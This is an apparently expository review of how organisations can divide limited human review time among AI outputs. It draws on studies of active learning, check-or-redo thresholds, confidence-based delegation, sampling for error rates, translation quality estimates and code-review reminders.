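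Baldridge and Palmer's experiment with Uspanteko is unusual because two linguists worked with real active learning for several hours and the team timed every example. One was an expert who spoke a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The other had never worked on Uspanteko and used a dictionary. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds for each part of a word, and the non-expert averaged 8.0 seconds.

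Each linguist worked under six conditions. The program chose clauses in their original order, at random or by uncertainty, and either showed suggested labels or didn't. In each of 56 rounds, the linguists labelled ten clauses under each condition, so that practice would affect all six about equally. The table shows how much each condition reduced the trained model's error compared with labelling in order without suggestions, averaged over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours).

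| Condition | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no suggestions | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty, no suggestions | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| In order, with suggestions | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random, with suggestions | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty, with suggestions | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Baldridge and Palmer conclude that the expert did best with uncertainty sampling and the non-expert with random choice plus suggestions. But the non-expert scored slightly higher with uncertainty sampling and no suggestions than with random choice plus suggestions. Combining uncertainty sampling with suggestions clearly failed, as the non-expert did worse with it than with random choice and no suggestions. Uncertainty sampling picks the clauses where the program's suggestions are least reliable, and someone who doesn't know the language well will have trouble noticing that they are wrong.

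So uncertainty sampling saved both people time without any prediction of how long each clause would take. This result is more encouraging than that of the nurse study. This study had only one expert and one non-expert, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them came from expertise. The expert had also revised her analysis of the language since the reference labels were made, so some of her considered decisions were scored as errors.

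The same experiment shows how a poor measure of labelling effort can mislead a manager who is comparing people. The non-expert with random choice and suggestions seemed to do better than the expert with uncertainty sampling when effort was measured by the number of word parts labelled, but the expert was clearly ahead when it was measured in seconds. Herde and colleagues describe a similar problem in screening medical articles for relevance to a research topic. Screening time depends on the article's length and complexity and on the reader, so a program needs a time estimate for each pair of article and reader. Screening only requires a yes-or-no answer, so it is closer to checking an AI output than marking names or word parts is.

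### Asking for an answer sooner

A program can limit how much of each item a person sees instead of predicting which items will be slow. In *Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2014) showed five people only the first few words of film reviews and asked them to label each review positive or negative, or answer "I don't know". The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, is the number of labels a person would give in an hour.

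| Words shown | Average time (seconds) | "Don't know" | Labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 53% | 297 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 33% | 294 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 24% | 251 |
| 75 | 15.9 | 12% | 199 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 13% | 188 |

Showing people 25 words of a review instead of 100 gives over 50% more labels per hour, although they decline to label one review in three. The team built simulated labellers that declined about as often as the real ones. After an hour of simulated labelling, a model trained with 25-word extracts had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.752 for 100-word extracts. The team describes this as a 17% reduction in error.

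Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues assumed that their simulated labellers were always right when they answered, because refusals were more common than mistakes in their user study. But a film review that opens with praise can end by advising against the film, so a labeller who reads only the opening may mislabel it. If shorter extracts lead to more wrong labels, their benefit would be smaller. The best length also varied with the material. For online posts about cars or aircraft, 50 words worked better than 25 in the simulation.

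The team also let the program choose the length for each document. It learned to predict whether a person would be able to answer, and picked the extract with the highest value of

benefit × chance of an answer ÷ time

This did at least as well as the best fixed length. But when the team treated every document as equally beneficial, the program learned that people could nearly always classify posts with a certain abbreviation in the subject line, and it kept choosing those posts. Only 2% of its requests ended in "I don't know", but the trained model soon stopped improving because the examples were so similar. A rule that rewards quick answers without a good measure of benefit can therefore waste time even when its predictions about people are correct.

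Short extracts suit tasks in which the evidence is spread throughout the text. A reader can often recognise a positive film review from its opening, but can't tell from 25 words of an AI-written report whether a calculation on its last page is right. When someone checks an AI output, reading a short extract is more useful for finding reasons to reject it than for deciding to accept it.

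## How should limited review time be divided among outputs?

A reviewer with limited time should spend each minute where it will probably save the most work or prevent the most harm. The best choice depends on how likely an error is and how serious it would be, as well as on how long the output takes to check.

### Check the draft or redo the work

Suppose someone needs a finished piece of work and has an AI draft of it. Checking the draft takes c minutes, doing the work from scratch takes r minutes, and the draft is right with probability p. If a failed draft means starting again, checking first takes an average of

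c + (1 − p) × r

minutes. This is less than r whenever p is greater than c/r. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, for example, it pays to check any draft with more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

In GDPval, assessing a deliverable took 109 minutes and doing the task took 404, which gives a threshold of 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with an expert working alone, whose speed is set to 1. In the one-draft column, the expert redoes the task if the draft is worse than human work. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

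| Model | Drafts preferred to human work | Speed with one draft | Speed with repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is below the threshold and slows the expert down, while the other three models are above it and save time. The same threshold applies to repeated drafts, because each one requires another check and has the same assumed chance of saving the full 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues think this assumption underestimates the models, since experts would improve their prompts and get faster at checking. But a failed draft is a sign that the model is bad at that task, which makes the next draft less likely to succeed.

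The 27% threshold is approximate. The graders were ranking deliverables against each other, so the 109 minutes may include time spent on competing ones. If assessing one deliverable took half as long, the threshold would be about 13.5%, and GPT-4o would nearly break even.

The assumption that a failed draft has to be redone from scratch matters even more. Lijo calculates that GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast if fixing a failed draft takes a full redo, and 3.56 times as fast if it takes no time. Even a perfect model couldn't exceed the upper limit, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking. If repairs took half as long as the original task, checking first would take at most 109 + 202 = 311 minutes, which is less than starting from scratch would take, however bad the model was.

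Averages can also mislead in decisions about a particular task. If a task takes one hour to do and 40 minutes to check, an AI draft needs at least a 67% chance of being right for checking it to save time on average. For a ten-hour task that takes an hour to check, the threshold is only 10%. Even a rough prediction of checking time is useful here, because the ratio of checking time to task time varies so much.

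### When there are several drafts to choose from

An AI system can often offer several candidate answers, and a person must choose between checking them and doing the work by hand. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*. A detection program proposes boxes around objects in photographs, and a person either checks them one at a time or draws a box by hand. The team assumed that a check takes 1.8 seconds and that drawing takes 25.5 or 7 seconds, depending on the drawing tool. Checking a box first therefore saves time on average only if its chance of being accepted is above 7% with the slower tool or 26% with the faster one.

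They proved that the fastest strategy is to check boxes in order of their chance of being accepted, highest first, as long as that chance is above the threshold, and then draw. Suppose three boxes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and drawing takes 7 seconds. Checking one box before drawing takes 5.30 seconds on average, checking up to two takes 5.15, and checking up to three takes 5.29. The third box isn't worth checking because its 20% chance is below the 26% threshold.

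The proof assumes that the chances are known and independent. In practice, the team trained a classifier to predict them from features such as the detector's score, the size of the box and the type of object. The table gives the average seconds per object in three of their six tests. The loose standard required a box to overlap the true one by 50%, and the strict standard required 70%.

| Strategy | Weak detector, slow drawing, loose standard | Weak detector, fast drawing, strict standard | Strong detector, fast drawing, loose standard |
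|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw | 25.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Check every proposed box, then draw | 17.37 | 31.82 | 3.18 |
| Check up to a fixed number (best of 1, 2 or 3), then draw | 16.38 | 7.62 | 2.45 |
| Use predicted chances | 12.64 | 6.81 | 2.73 |

Using the predicted chances was clearly faster than the best fixed number of checks in three of the six tests, equally fast in two and slower in one. The predictions helped most in the first test. In the second, checking every box took over four times as long as drawing. In the third, the detector was so good that checking up to two boxes every time was slightly faster than using the predictions.

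The annotators were simulated, and every check took 1.8 seconds. The experiment therefore shows the value of predicting whether an output is acceptable, but not the value of predicting how long a check will take.

The best strategy also moved from mostly drawing boxes to mostly checking them as the detector improved with retraining on the boxes collected so far. An organisation that sets a check-or-redo threshold should likewise update its estimate of p whenever it changes models.

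### Choosing which outputs to check

Often nobody will redo the work, and the choice is between checking an output and letting it through. If each check is all or nothing, a natural method is to rank outputs by

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it ÷ checking time

This is the expected loss prevented per minute. It resembles the ratio used in active learning, with prevented loss in place of training benefit.

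The reviewer in the earlier example has one hour, 24 outputs that take one minute each to check, and six that take twenty minutes each. In this example, every output has a 10% chance of containing an error, a check always finds it, and missing an error in a quick output leads to 60 minutes of later work. The table shows the expected minutes of later work prevented by each way of using the hour.

| Cost of missing an error in a slow output | 24 quick, 1 slow | 20 quick, 2 slow | 3 slow |
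|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 150 | 132 | 18 |
| 600 minutes | 204 | 240 | 180 |
| 1,500 minutes | 294 | 420 | 450 |

Checking a quick output prevents 6 minutes of loss per minute of review. Checking a slow one prevents 0.3, 3 or 7.5, depending on the row. The ranking gives the best plan in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. There, it puts all the quick outputs first, which leaves 36 minutes, enough to check one slow output with 16 minutes unused. Skipping four quick outputs to make room for a second slow one would prevent 36 more minutes of loss overall.

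The ranking fails because checking a single output can take a large share of the available time. If no output takes more than 5% of the budget, the ranking prevents at least 95% of the loss that the best selection would, so the problem is small for a team planning a whole week. A reviewer with only an hour can use a program to find the best combination, as the head-scan team did for its 100 hours of labelling, or start the second slow output and finish it in the next session.

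A second failure is that the ranking adds up the benefits of checks as if they were independent. If ten reports copy the same figure from one spreadsheet, checking that figure once protects all ten, but the ranking would count the benefit ten times. The ranking can also leave the same slow outputs unchecked week after week, unless the organisation audits some at random.

A reviewer should skip the slow outputs in the first row of the table even if they have time to spare, because 20 minutes of checking prevents only 6 minutes of expected loss.

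### Choosing how long to check

A reviewer can also choose to spend two minutes on an output or twenty. Longer reviews find more errors, but usually with diminishing returns. One simple model is that a review of t minutes catches an existing error with probability

1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ is larger for outputs that are slower to check. A review of τ minutes catches 63% of errors, and one twice as long catches 86%.

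Let v be the expected loss at stake, which is the chance of an error times the cost of missing it. A review of t minutes prevents an expected loss of v × (1 − exp(−t/τ)), so the value of a further minute is the slope of this curve:

(v/τ) × exp(−t/τ)

This starts at v/τ and falls as the review continues. If a further minute is worth more on one output than on another, the reviewer can prevent more loss by moving time between them. In the best plan, a further minute is therefore worth the same amount, λ, on every output that gets any time. Setting the slope equal to λ and solving for t gives

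t = τ × ln(v/(λτ))

An output gets no review if v/τ is below λ, because even the first minute would be better spent on another output. One can find λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the review times add up to the minutes available.

In a hypothetical example, a quick output has a τ of 5 minutes and a slow one has a τ of 20 minutes.

| Stakes (quick, slow) | Minutes available | Minutes on quick output | Minutes on slow output |
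|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10, 40 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 10, 10 | 60 | 17.5 | 42.5 |

When the stakes are equal and the reviewer has ten minutes, most of the time goes to the output that is quick to check, because its errors are easier to find. With only five minutes, the slow output gets none. With an hour, the slow output gets more than twice as much time as the quick one, because the reviewer has already found most of the easy-to-find errors. Whether a hard-to-check output deserves more or less time than an easy one therefore depends on the total review time as well as the stakes.

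Under this plan, the expected loss that remains in an output after review is λτ, so even the best division of time leaves more risk in outputs that are slow to check. With equal stakes and ten minutes, the remaining loss is about 2.2 for the quick output and 8.8 for the slow one.

The example also suggests how much it helps to know checking times. If the stakes were equal, a reviewer who wrongly assumed that τ was 10 for both outputs would split the ten minutes evenly and prevent a loss of 8.5 instead of 8.9. With stakes of 10 and 40, the same reviewer would spend all ten minutes on the slow output and prevent a loss of 15.7 instead of 16.5. Both results are about 5% below what the best plan achieves. Ignoring the difference in stakes has a larger effect. A reviewer who used the equal-stakes plan when the stakes were 10 and 40 would prevent a loss of only 12.4, about a quarter less than the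 best plan. Better time estimates might matter more with hundreds of outputs and a long tail of checking times.

Lijo's formula for the best checking time for a single output is the special case where loss is measured in minutes and λ equals 1. Lijo traces the formula to search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

There is little direct evidence that checking follows an exponential curve. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers checked a draft by looking up figures one at a time in company accounts. They caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure in the draft. Returns diminished at first, but an exponential curve never reaches 100%. The curve would also be wrong for a report that takes ten minutes to understand before a reviewer can spot any error. A five-minute review of that report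 would be wasted, so the reviewer should either spend more than ten minutes on it or skip it.

In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. If τ is 5 minutes and the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, the average loss is 33.5 minutes per output, including the loss from errors that get through. If the reviewer thinks errors are ten times more common than they are, the loss is 7 minutes. These figures apply when the reviewer would still do some checking despite the mistake. When the error rate is uncertain, checking too much therefore does less harm than checking too little, although with a fixed budget the extra minutes have to come from other outputs.

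### Leaving confident cases to the AI

The AI's own confidence can sometimes be used to estimate the chance that an output is wrong. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to test whether people should judge every case or only those where the AI is unsure. Participants decided whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up. GPT-4o, without web access, gave each statement a probability of being true. The team adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

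The participants judged statements written by people, not AI outputs. But deciding whether a claim is correct is a large part of checking many AI outputs, and the team recorded how long those decisions took.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The team then tested several policies on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those nobody looked at.

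| Who decides | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |

Leaving the confident cases to the AI raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut human time by 24.5 seconds per statement, or 55%, compared with having people judge every statement with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases made no clear difference to accuracy.

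People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

Even the best policy added only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy over the AI alone, and it took 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct verdict. That much time may be justified for a medical claim but not for a trivial one.

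The team chose the cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.69 to maximise accuracy, without considering human time. At the cutoffs, a person is no more accurate than the AI, so checking those statements doesn't improve accuracy. A reviewer with limited time should concentrate on statements rated near 0.5, where a person adds about 12 percentage points of accuracy. If each statement takes about 44 seconds to check, each additional correct verdict takes around six minutes.

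As models improve, people need to review fewer outputs, and their review adds less accuracy. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. They predict that the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Human judgement would add 0.4 percentage points of accuracy over the AI alone, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so human judgement may add even less than predicted.

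The policy depends on probabilities that match real error rates. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the probabilities using about 42,000 statements with known answers. An organisation that wants to stop checking its AI's confident outputs would first have to check a sample of them to learn how often they are wrong.

### Sampling to estimate error rates

An organisation should divide review time differently when it wants to estimate error rates than when it wants to catch errors. Suppose it wants to estimate the error rate for each of several kinds of output. If it checks n outputs of one kind, the variance of the estimated rate is A/n, where A is the variance of individual results. If each result is either right or wrong and the error rate is e, then A is e × (1 − e). The spread is the square root of A.

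Let w be the importance of accuracy for that kind of output, and c the minutes that each check takes. One more check reduces the weighted variance wA/n by about wA/n², so the reduction per minute is wA/(cn²). The best plan makes this equal for every kind, which means that

n is proportional to √(wA/c)

This is a version of a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If the aim is to estimate the error rate for all outputs together, w for each kind of output is the square of its share of the total. The number of checks for each kind is then proportional to its share times its spread, divided by the square root of its checking time.

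For example, suppose half of an organisation's outputs are summaries that take 2 minutes to check and half are analyses that take 18. If 10% of summaries and 50% of analyses contain an error, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. With 600 minutes, the rule allocates enough time to check 50 summaries and about 28 analyses, and the estimated overall error rate has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Checking 30 of each would give 5.3, so the rule is barely better than checking equal numbers here. Spending 300 minutes on each kind would be worse, at 6.2.

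Because the rule uses the square root of checking time, it puts slow outputs at less of a disadvantage than ranking by loss prevented per minute does. If one kind of output takes nine times as long to check as another and is otherwise the same, it still gets a third as many checks. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in predicted checking time. If the prediction is twice the true time, the number of checks falls by about 30% relative to the other kinds, not by half.

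The spread is unknown before checking begins. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) propose a way to estimate it as checking proceeds. They combine many cheap AI predictions with a few human answers to estimate quantities such as the average answer to a survey question. Here A is the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction.

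The method collects three human answers to each question and then repeatedly picks the question with the highest value of wA/(cn²). For A, it uses its current estimate plus a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with few answers. Without this margin, a question whose first few answers happened to agree would look easy, and the method might rarely return to it.

In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 human answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of an ideal plan based on the true spread of answers to each question, compared with 36.4% for an equal number of answers per question. The method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 18% to 23% fewer answers. On a real survey of 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5%, because equal allocation was only about 10% worse than the ideal there.

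These tests don't measure the value of predicting checking time, because every answer in the main comparisons took the same time to check. Ye and colleagues also constructed scenarios in which checking time, importance and difficulty were unequal. Compared with equal allocation, their method reduced the error by up to 18% when one of these varied and by up to 40% when they varied together. But the program was given the checking times in advance, so it didn't have to predict them.

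### When the estimated times are wrong

Like the ratio rule in active learning, ranking outputs by loss prevented per minute of review tends to favour those whose review times are underestimated. Adjusting the time estimates towards their average can correct the planned total review time and improve the ranking.

Suppose half of all outputs take 10 minutes to check and half take 40, and an estimate of which is right 80% of the time. Of the outputs estimated at 10 minutes, one in five takes 40, so they average 16 minutes. A reviewer who sets aside 100 minutes for ten of them will need 160 on average. Outputs estimated at 40 minutes average only 34, because one in five takes 10.

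The adjustment moves each estimate towards the overall average of 25 minutes:

adjusted time = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is 0.6, which turns 10 into 16 and 40 into 34. An organisation can find k by plotting actual against estimated times for past outputs and measuring the slope of the best-fitting line. The records must include outputs with long estimates, but a reviewer who always follows the ranking won't record times for those.

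If all outputs have the same stakes and equally reliable estimates, the adjustment makes the planned total realistic but doesn't change the order of the outputs. When stakes differ, it can also change the order. Suppose checking one output would prevent a loss of 30 and is estimated to take 10 minutes, while checking another would prevent a loss of 80 and is estimated to take 40. With the original estimates, checking prevents a loss of 3.0 per minute for the first output and 2.0 for the second, so the first ranks higher. With the adjusted times, the figures are 1.9 and 2.4, so the second ranks higher. Over many such choices, time spent on outputs like the second prevents about 25% more loss than the same time spent on outputs like the first.

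The order can also change when some estimates are less reliable than others. For an unfamiliar kind of output with few past timings, k might be only 0.2, and an estimate of 10 minutes would become 22 minutes. A model fitted to many recorded times may need no adjustment. If its estimates are too close together, the slope is above 1 and the same formula spreads them out.

Estimates of error rates have the same problem. Lijo considers tasks that an AI gets right exactly 80% of the time. If someone audits ten drafts of each task and calls it reliable when at least nine pass, about 38% of the tasks qualify by luck. Their measured success rate is 93%, but their true rate is still 80%, so an organisation that stopped checking them would let through nearly three times as many errors as it expected. Lijo proposes selecting the tasks using half of the drafts and measuring their success rate on the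 other half. An organisation can do the same with checking times, using one set of timings to choose which kinds of output to review and a separate set to estimate how many hours the reviews will take.

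## Do these predictions help human reviewers in practice?

Very few studies have given working reviewers a prediction of how long an output will take to check. The clinical-text study, which used predicted labelling times to choose sentences for real labellers, came close, but labelling is a different task from checking. Most other trials used an estimate of quality or risk, or a prediction of how long a piece of work would wait. In several, people worked faster or waited less, but few trials also measured how many errors people missed.

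### Showing translators a quality estimate

Three experiments tested whether translators correct machine translations faster when software shows them an estimate of each translation's quality. None of the experiments showed translators a prediction of how long a correction would take.

The earliest study is *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* by Turchi, Negri and Federico (2015). Four professional translators corrected an Italian translation of an English software manual. A green flag meant that correcting a sentence should be faster than translating it from scratch, and a red flag meant the opposite. The program set the flag by predicting the share of words the translator would change, based on that translator's corrections to an earlier part of the manual. Each translator saw a grey flag instead on a random half of the 847 test segments.

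Translators took 8.09 seconds per word to correct text with coloured flags and 9.59 with grey ones. This 16% difference could easily be due to chance, because one translator averaged 2.3 seconds per word and another 13.8. The team then adjusted for each person's usual speed and compared times for the same segment. Correction was faster with a coloured flag in 51.7% of comparisons, which was statistically significant but very close to half.

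The flags helped most with sentences of 6 to 20 words that needed moderate editing, where they saved about 0.66 seconds per word. This makes sense, because the choice between correcting and retranslating is hardest for such sentences. However, the team looked at many combinations of length and quality and this was the best result, so this estimate is probably too high. They didn't measure how many errors remained in the finished translations.

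Liu, Dai and Li (2025) found a larger effect in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*. They asked 31 first-year master's students to correct Chinese translations of short English news texts. A week later, the students corrected a different set of texts, this time with a grade beside each sentence. An A meant the sentence needed little editing, a B a moderate amount, and a C extensive editing or a new translation. Average correction time fell by a quarter, from 1.27 to 0.95 seconds per word, which saves about a minute and a half on a 300-word text.

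All the students did the graded task second, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The two tasks also used different texts, though they were similar in length, readability and translation quality. Nobody assessed the finished translations, so the students may have saved time by leaving more errors. Of the 12 students the team interviewed, five thought the grades made them faster and one thought they made her slower.

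Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, highlighted suspect words instead of grading sentences. Their study involved 42 professional translators, of whom 24 did the timed work, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three translators worked without highlights and nine worked with one of three types:

- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked
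- highlights where the translation system itself was uncertain
- highlights where at least two of three other professionals had made a change.

None of these types of highlight made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more than the type used. The team also compared each translator's speed with their speed on later documents without highlights. Among those who had worked with highlights, two-thirds were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical abstracts, while two-thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts.

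Unlike the other two teams, Sarti and colleagues measured missed errors. They planted 13 serious mistakes in the translations, such as changed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. That is at most two or three extra errors per translator, but in real work such errors could matter more than a few seconds per sentence. Still, most of the translators said that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

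### Why the results differ

Inaccurate estimates are probably not the main reason for the disappointing results with professionals. Highlights based on other professionals' changes should have been the most accurate, but they didn't reliably save time either. In the experiment with coloured flags, about 80% of the flags were correct. Even when Turchi and colleagues removed the sentences with wrong flags, the coloured version was faster in at most about 56% of comparisons. Of the earlier studies that Liu and colleagues review, one found that accurate scores reduced correction time, but another found no significant effect even when the scores were accurate.

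The form of the estimate may matter more. A translator can glance at a grade and move on, but each highlighted word needs a separate decision. Sarti and colleagues found that sentences with more highlighted text took longer to correct, though those sentences may also have been harder. They suggest that highlights in biomedical texts led translators to check terminology, which is slow, while highlights in social media posts mostly marked style issues that were quick to fix. Liu's students worked on news texts that required no specialist knowledge, and they weren't allowed dictionaries, so a poor grade couldn't prompt them to look something up, as it might in ordinary work.

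Students may also benefit more than professionals because they are less sure of their own judgement. Liu and colleagues found no sign that better-qualified students benefited less, but only eight of the 31 were in the better-qualified group and none had worked as a professional translator.

The order of the tasks could account for part of the gap. Practice would have made the grades look better in the student experiment, where the graded task came second, and the highlights look worse in QE4PE, where the comparison task without highlights came last. Task order can't explain why highlights seemed to help with one kind of text and not the other. Turchi and colleagues mixed coloured and grey flags at random within one document, so practice affected both equally. Their design is the most reliable of the three for measuring speed, and their results suggest that a sentence-level estimate saves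 professionals little time. But with only four translators, the study can't rule out a saving as large as the students'.

People also responded differently to the same tool. Italian translators with highlights made more than twice as many edits as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights made a third fewer. Only three people in each language worked without highlights, so these comparisons depend heavily on a few individuals. Still, an organisation that adds such estimates to its review software should measure the effect on its own reviewers, including how much they edit and which errors they miss.

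### Reminders about overdue code changes

Software companies have tested predictions on a much larger scale, but they used them to reduce waiting. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Microsoft that predicts how many hours a pull request will stay open. If a pull request exceeds its predicted time and nobody has worked on it in the past 24 hours, the system works out whether the author or a reviewer is holding it up and sends that person a single reminder.

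The team ran a randomised trial on 12,356 overdue pull requests from 147 code repositories.

| Reminder | Pull requests | Average hours open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,856 | 197.2 |
| Based on predicted time alone | 4,117 | 112.6 |
| Also based on recent activity and who is holding things up | 4,383 | 77.7 |

The full version of Nudge reduced the average time by 61%, or about 120 hours. Almost all of the time saved must be waiting time. Maddila and colleagues say that Nudge doesn't reduce the total effort, and that people who respond to a reminder put off other work. Pull requests are often waiting for their authors rather than for reviewers, as were 130 of 200 that had been open for at least two weeks.

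The trial didn't measure checking time or missed errors. Maddila and colleagues assume that reminders don't affect the quality of reviews, but they acknowledge that people might rush, and they leave the question to future work.

It also isn't clear how much the prediction contributed. Its mean absolute error was 32.6 hours, compared with 36.4 for always guessing the average, and the trial had no group that received reminders after a fixed delay for comparison. The other parts of the system clearly mattered. When reminders depended on predicted time alone, 53% of the developers who gave a verdict rejected them as unhelpful, but only 22% did with the full version.

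Meta uses a fixed threshold instead of a prediction. Chen and colleagues recommended this because they had concluded that time in review can't be modelled accurately. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes the resulting system, which reminds reviewers about changes that have had no action for 24 hours. In a randomised trial with more than 30,000 engineers, it reduced time in review by 6.8%, a result that was only just statistically significant. It had no significant effect on how long reviewers spent looking at changes, which is direct evidence that the reminders reduced waiting rather than checking.

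Meta's much smaller reduction is an average over all code changes, including the many that never needed a reminder, while Microsoft's covers only overdue ones. Microsoft also randomised individual pull requests, so reviewers may have attended to those with reminders at the expense of those without, which would exaggerate the reminders' effect. Meta reduced this problem by assigning whole groups of engineers to receive reminders or not.

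Meta (2022) calls the time reviewers spend looking at a change "Eyeball Time" and uses it as a safeguard, because a fall could mean that people are approving changes without reading them. Similarly, if reviewers speed up after they start seeing predictions from a tool that predicts checking time, they may be wasting less time or checking less carefully.

Displaying a prediction could also influence how long people take. Maddila and colleagues normally hide Nudge's predictions from developers, partly because a predicted completion time might become self-fulfilling and cause unnecessary delay. For checking, the greater danger is probably that a reviewer who sees "5 minutes" beside an output will stop after five minutes, even if it needs ten. Using the prediction only to plan the queue would avoid this.

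### A queue ordered by predicted review time

The closest test of that idea comes from government archives, where officials must check documents for sensitive information before releasing them to the public. In *Towards Maximising Openness in Digital Sensitivity Review using Reviewing Time Predictions*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2018) recorded how long 16 volunteers from the UK government archive took to review documents. The average was between five and six and a half minutes. Reviewers also marked any sensitive passages, so the times include some labelling.

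The team adjusted the times for each reviewer's usual speed and fitted a linear model with ten features, including the number of sentences, four measures of reading difficulty, and how many documents the reviewer had already done. On later reviews by the same people, the model explained 27% of the variance, compared with about 42% for the best models of correction time in translation. Its typical error was 261 seconds, versus about 306 for always guessing the average.

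McDonald and colleagues then simulated reviewers working through the documents in different orders. When 70% of the documents were sensitive, starting with the shortest predicted review times let the simulated reviewers release about 200 more documents per 100 hours than starting with the shortest documents. The archive's reviewers currently work in chronological order.

Part of this gain probably comes from information that wouldn't be available in a real queue. One of the model's features is whether the document is sensitive, which is what the reviewer is trying to decide. McDonald and colleagues note that in practice a classifier would have to supply this, but the simulation seems to have used the reviewers' actual verdicts. If documents without sensitive passages take less time because there is nothing to mark, a model given the verdicts will tend to put releasable documents first. Without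 the verdict and the count of earlier reviews, the model explained only 11% of the variance.

The volunteers never worked through a reordered queue, and the study didn't measure how often they missed sensitive material. No published trial in any field seems to have had people work through a queue ordered by predicted checking time.

### How working queues are ordered

Queues already in use mostly rank cases by urgency or risk. In radiology, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes programs that move scans with signs of an emergency to the front of the list. In one hospital deployment, the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. Like Nudge, these programs reduce waiting but don't predict how long a reading will take. The review also reports that they correctly identify over 80% of urgent cases on average. An urgent scan that the program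 misses stays in its ordinary place or waits longer because others have moved ahead of it.

Research on content moderation comes closer to using review time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the cost of leaving a post unreviewed as proportional to the views it receives in the meantime. Queueing theory has a standard method for such cases, called the cμ rule, which puts items in order of

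cost of waiting per minute ÷ expected review time

Suppose one post does 10 units of harm per minute until its review is finished, and the review takes 5 minutes. Another does 6 units per minute and takes 1 minute to review. Dividing harm per minute by review time gives the first post a score of 2 and the second a score of 6, so the reviewer should start with the second, even though it does less harm per minute. The total harm is then 6 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 66 units, compared with 10 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 86 if the reviewer starts with the first.

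*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts this rule to cases where an AI model sorts posts into categories and sometimes makes mistakes. The rule requires only an average review time for each category, which is much easier to obtain than a prediction for each post. The paper tests its method in a simulation built from real online comments, not with working moderators.

An estimate of risk can also indicate how long an item will take to check. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of a German breast screening programme, an AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal based on their estimated likelihood of cancer. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading these and 67 seconds reading the rest. The study recorded reading times only for radiologists who used the AI, so it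 can't show whether the tags made them read faster or whether normal examinations are quicker to read anyway.

The researchers also worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in screening without the AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for further tests. Based on average reading times, skipping these examinations, which were 57% of the total, would have saved radiologists only about 43% of their reading time, because they were quicker to read than the rest. An organisation that estimates its time savings from the number of outputs it stops checking will likewise overestimate them if those outputs are the quicker ones to check.

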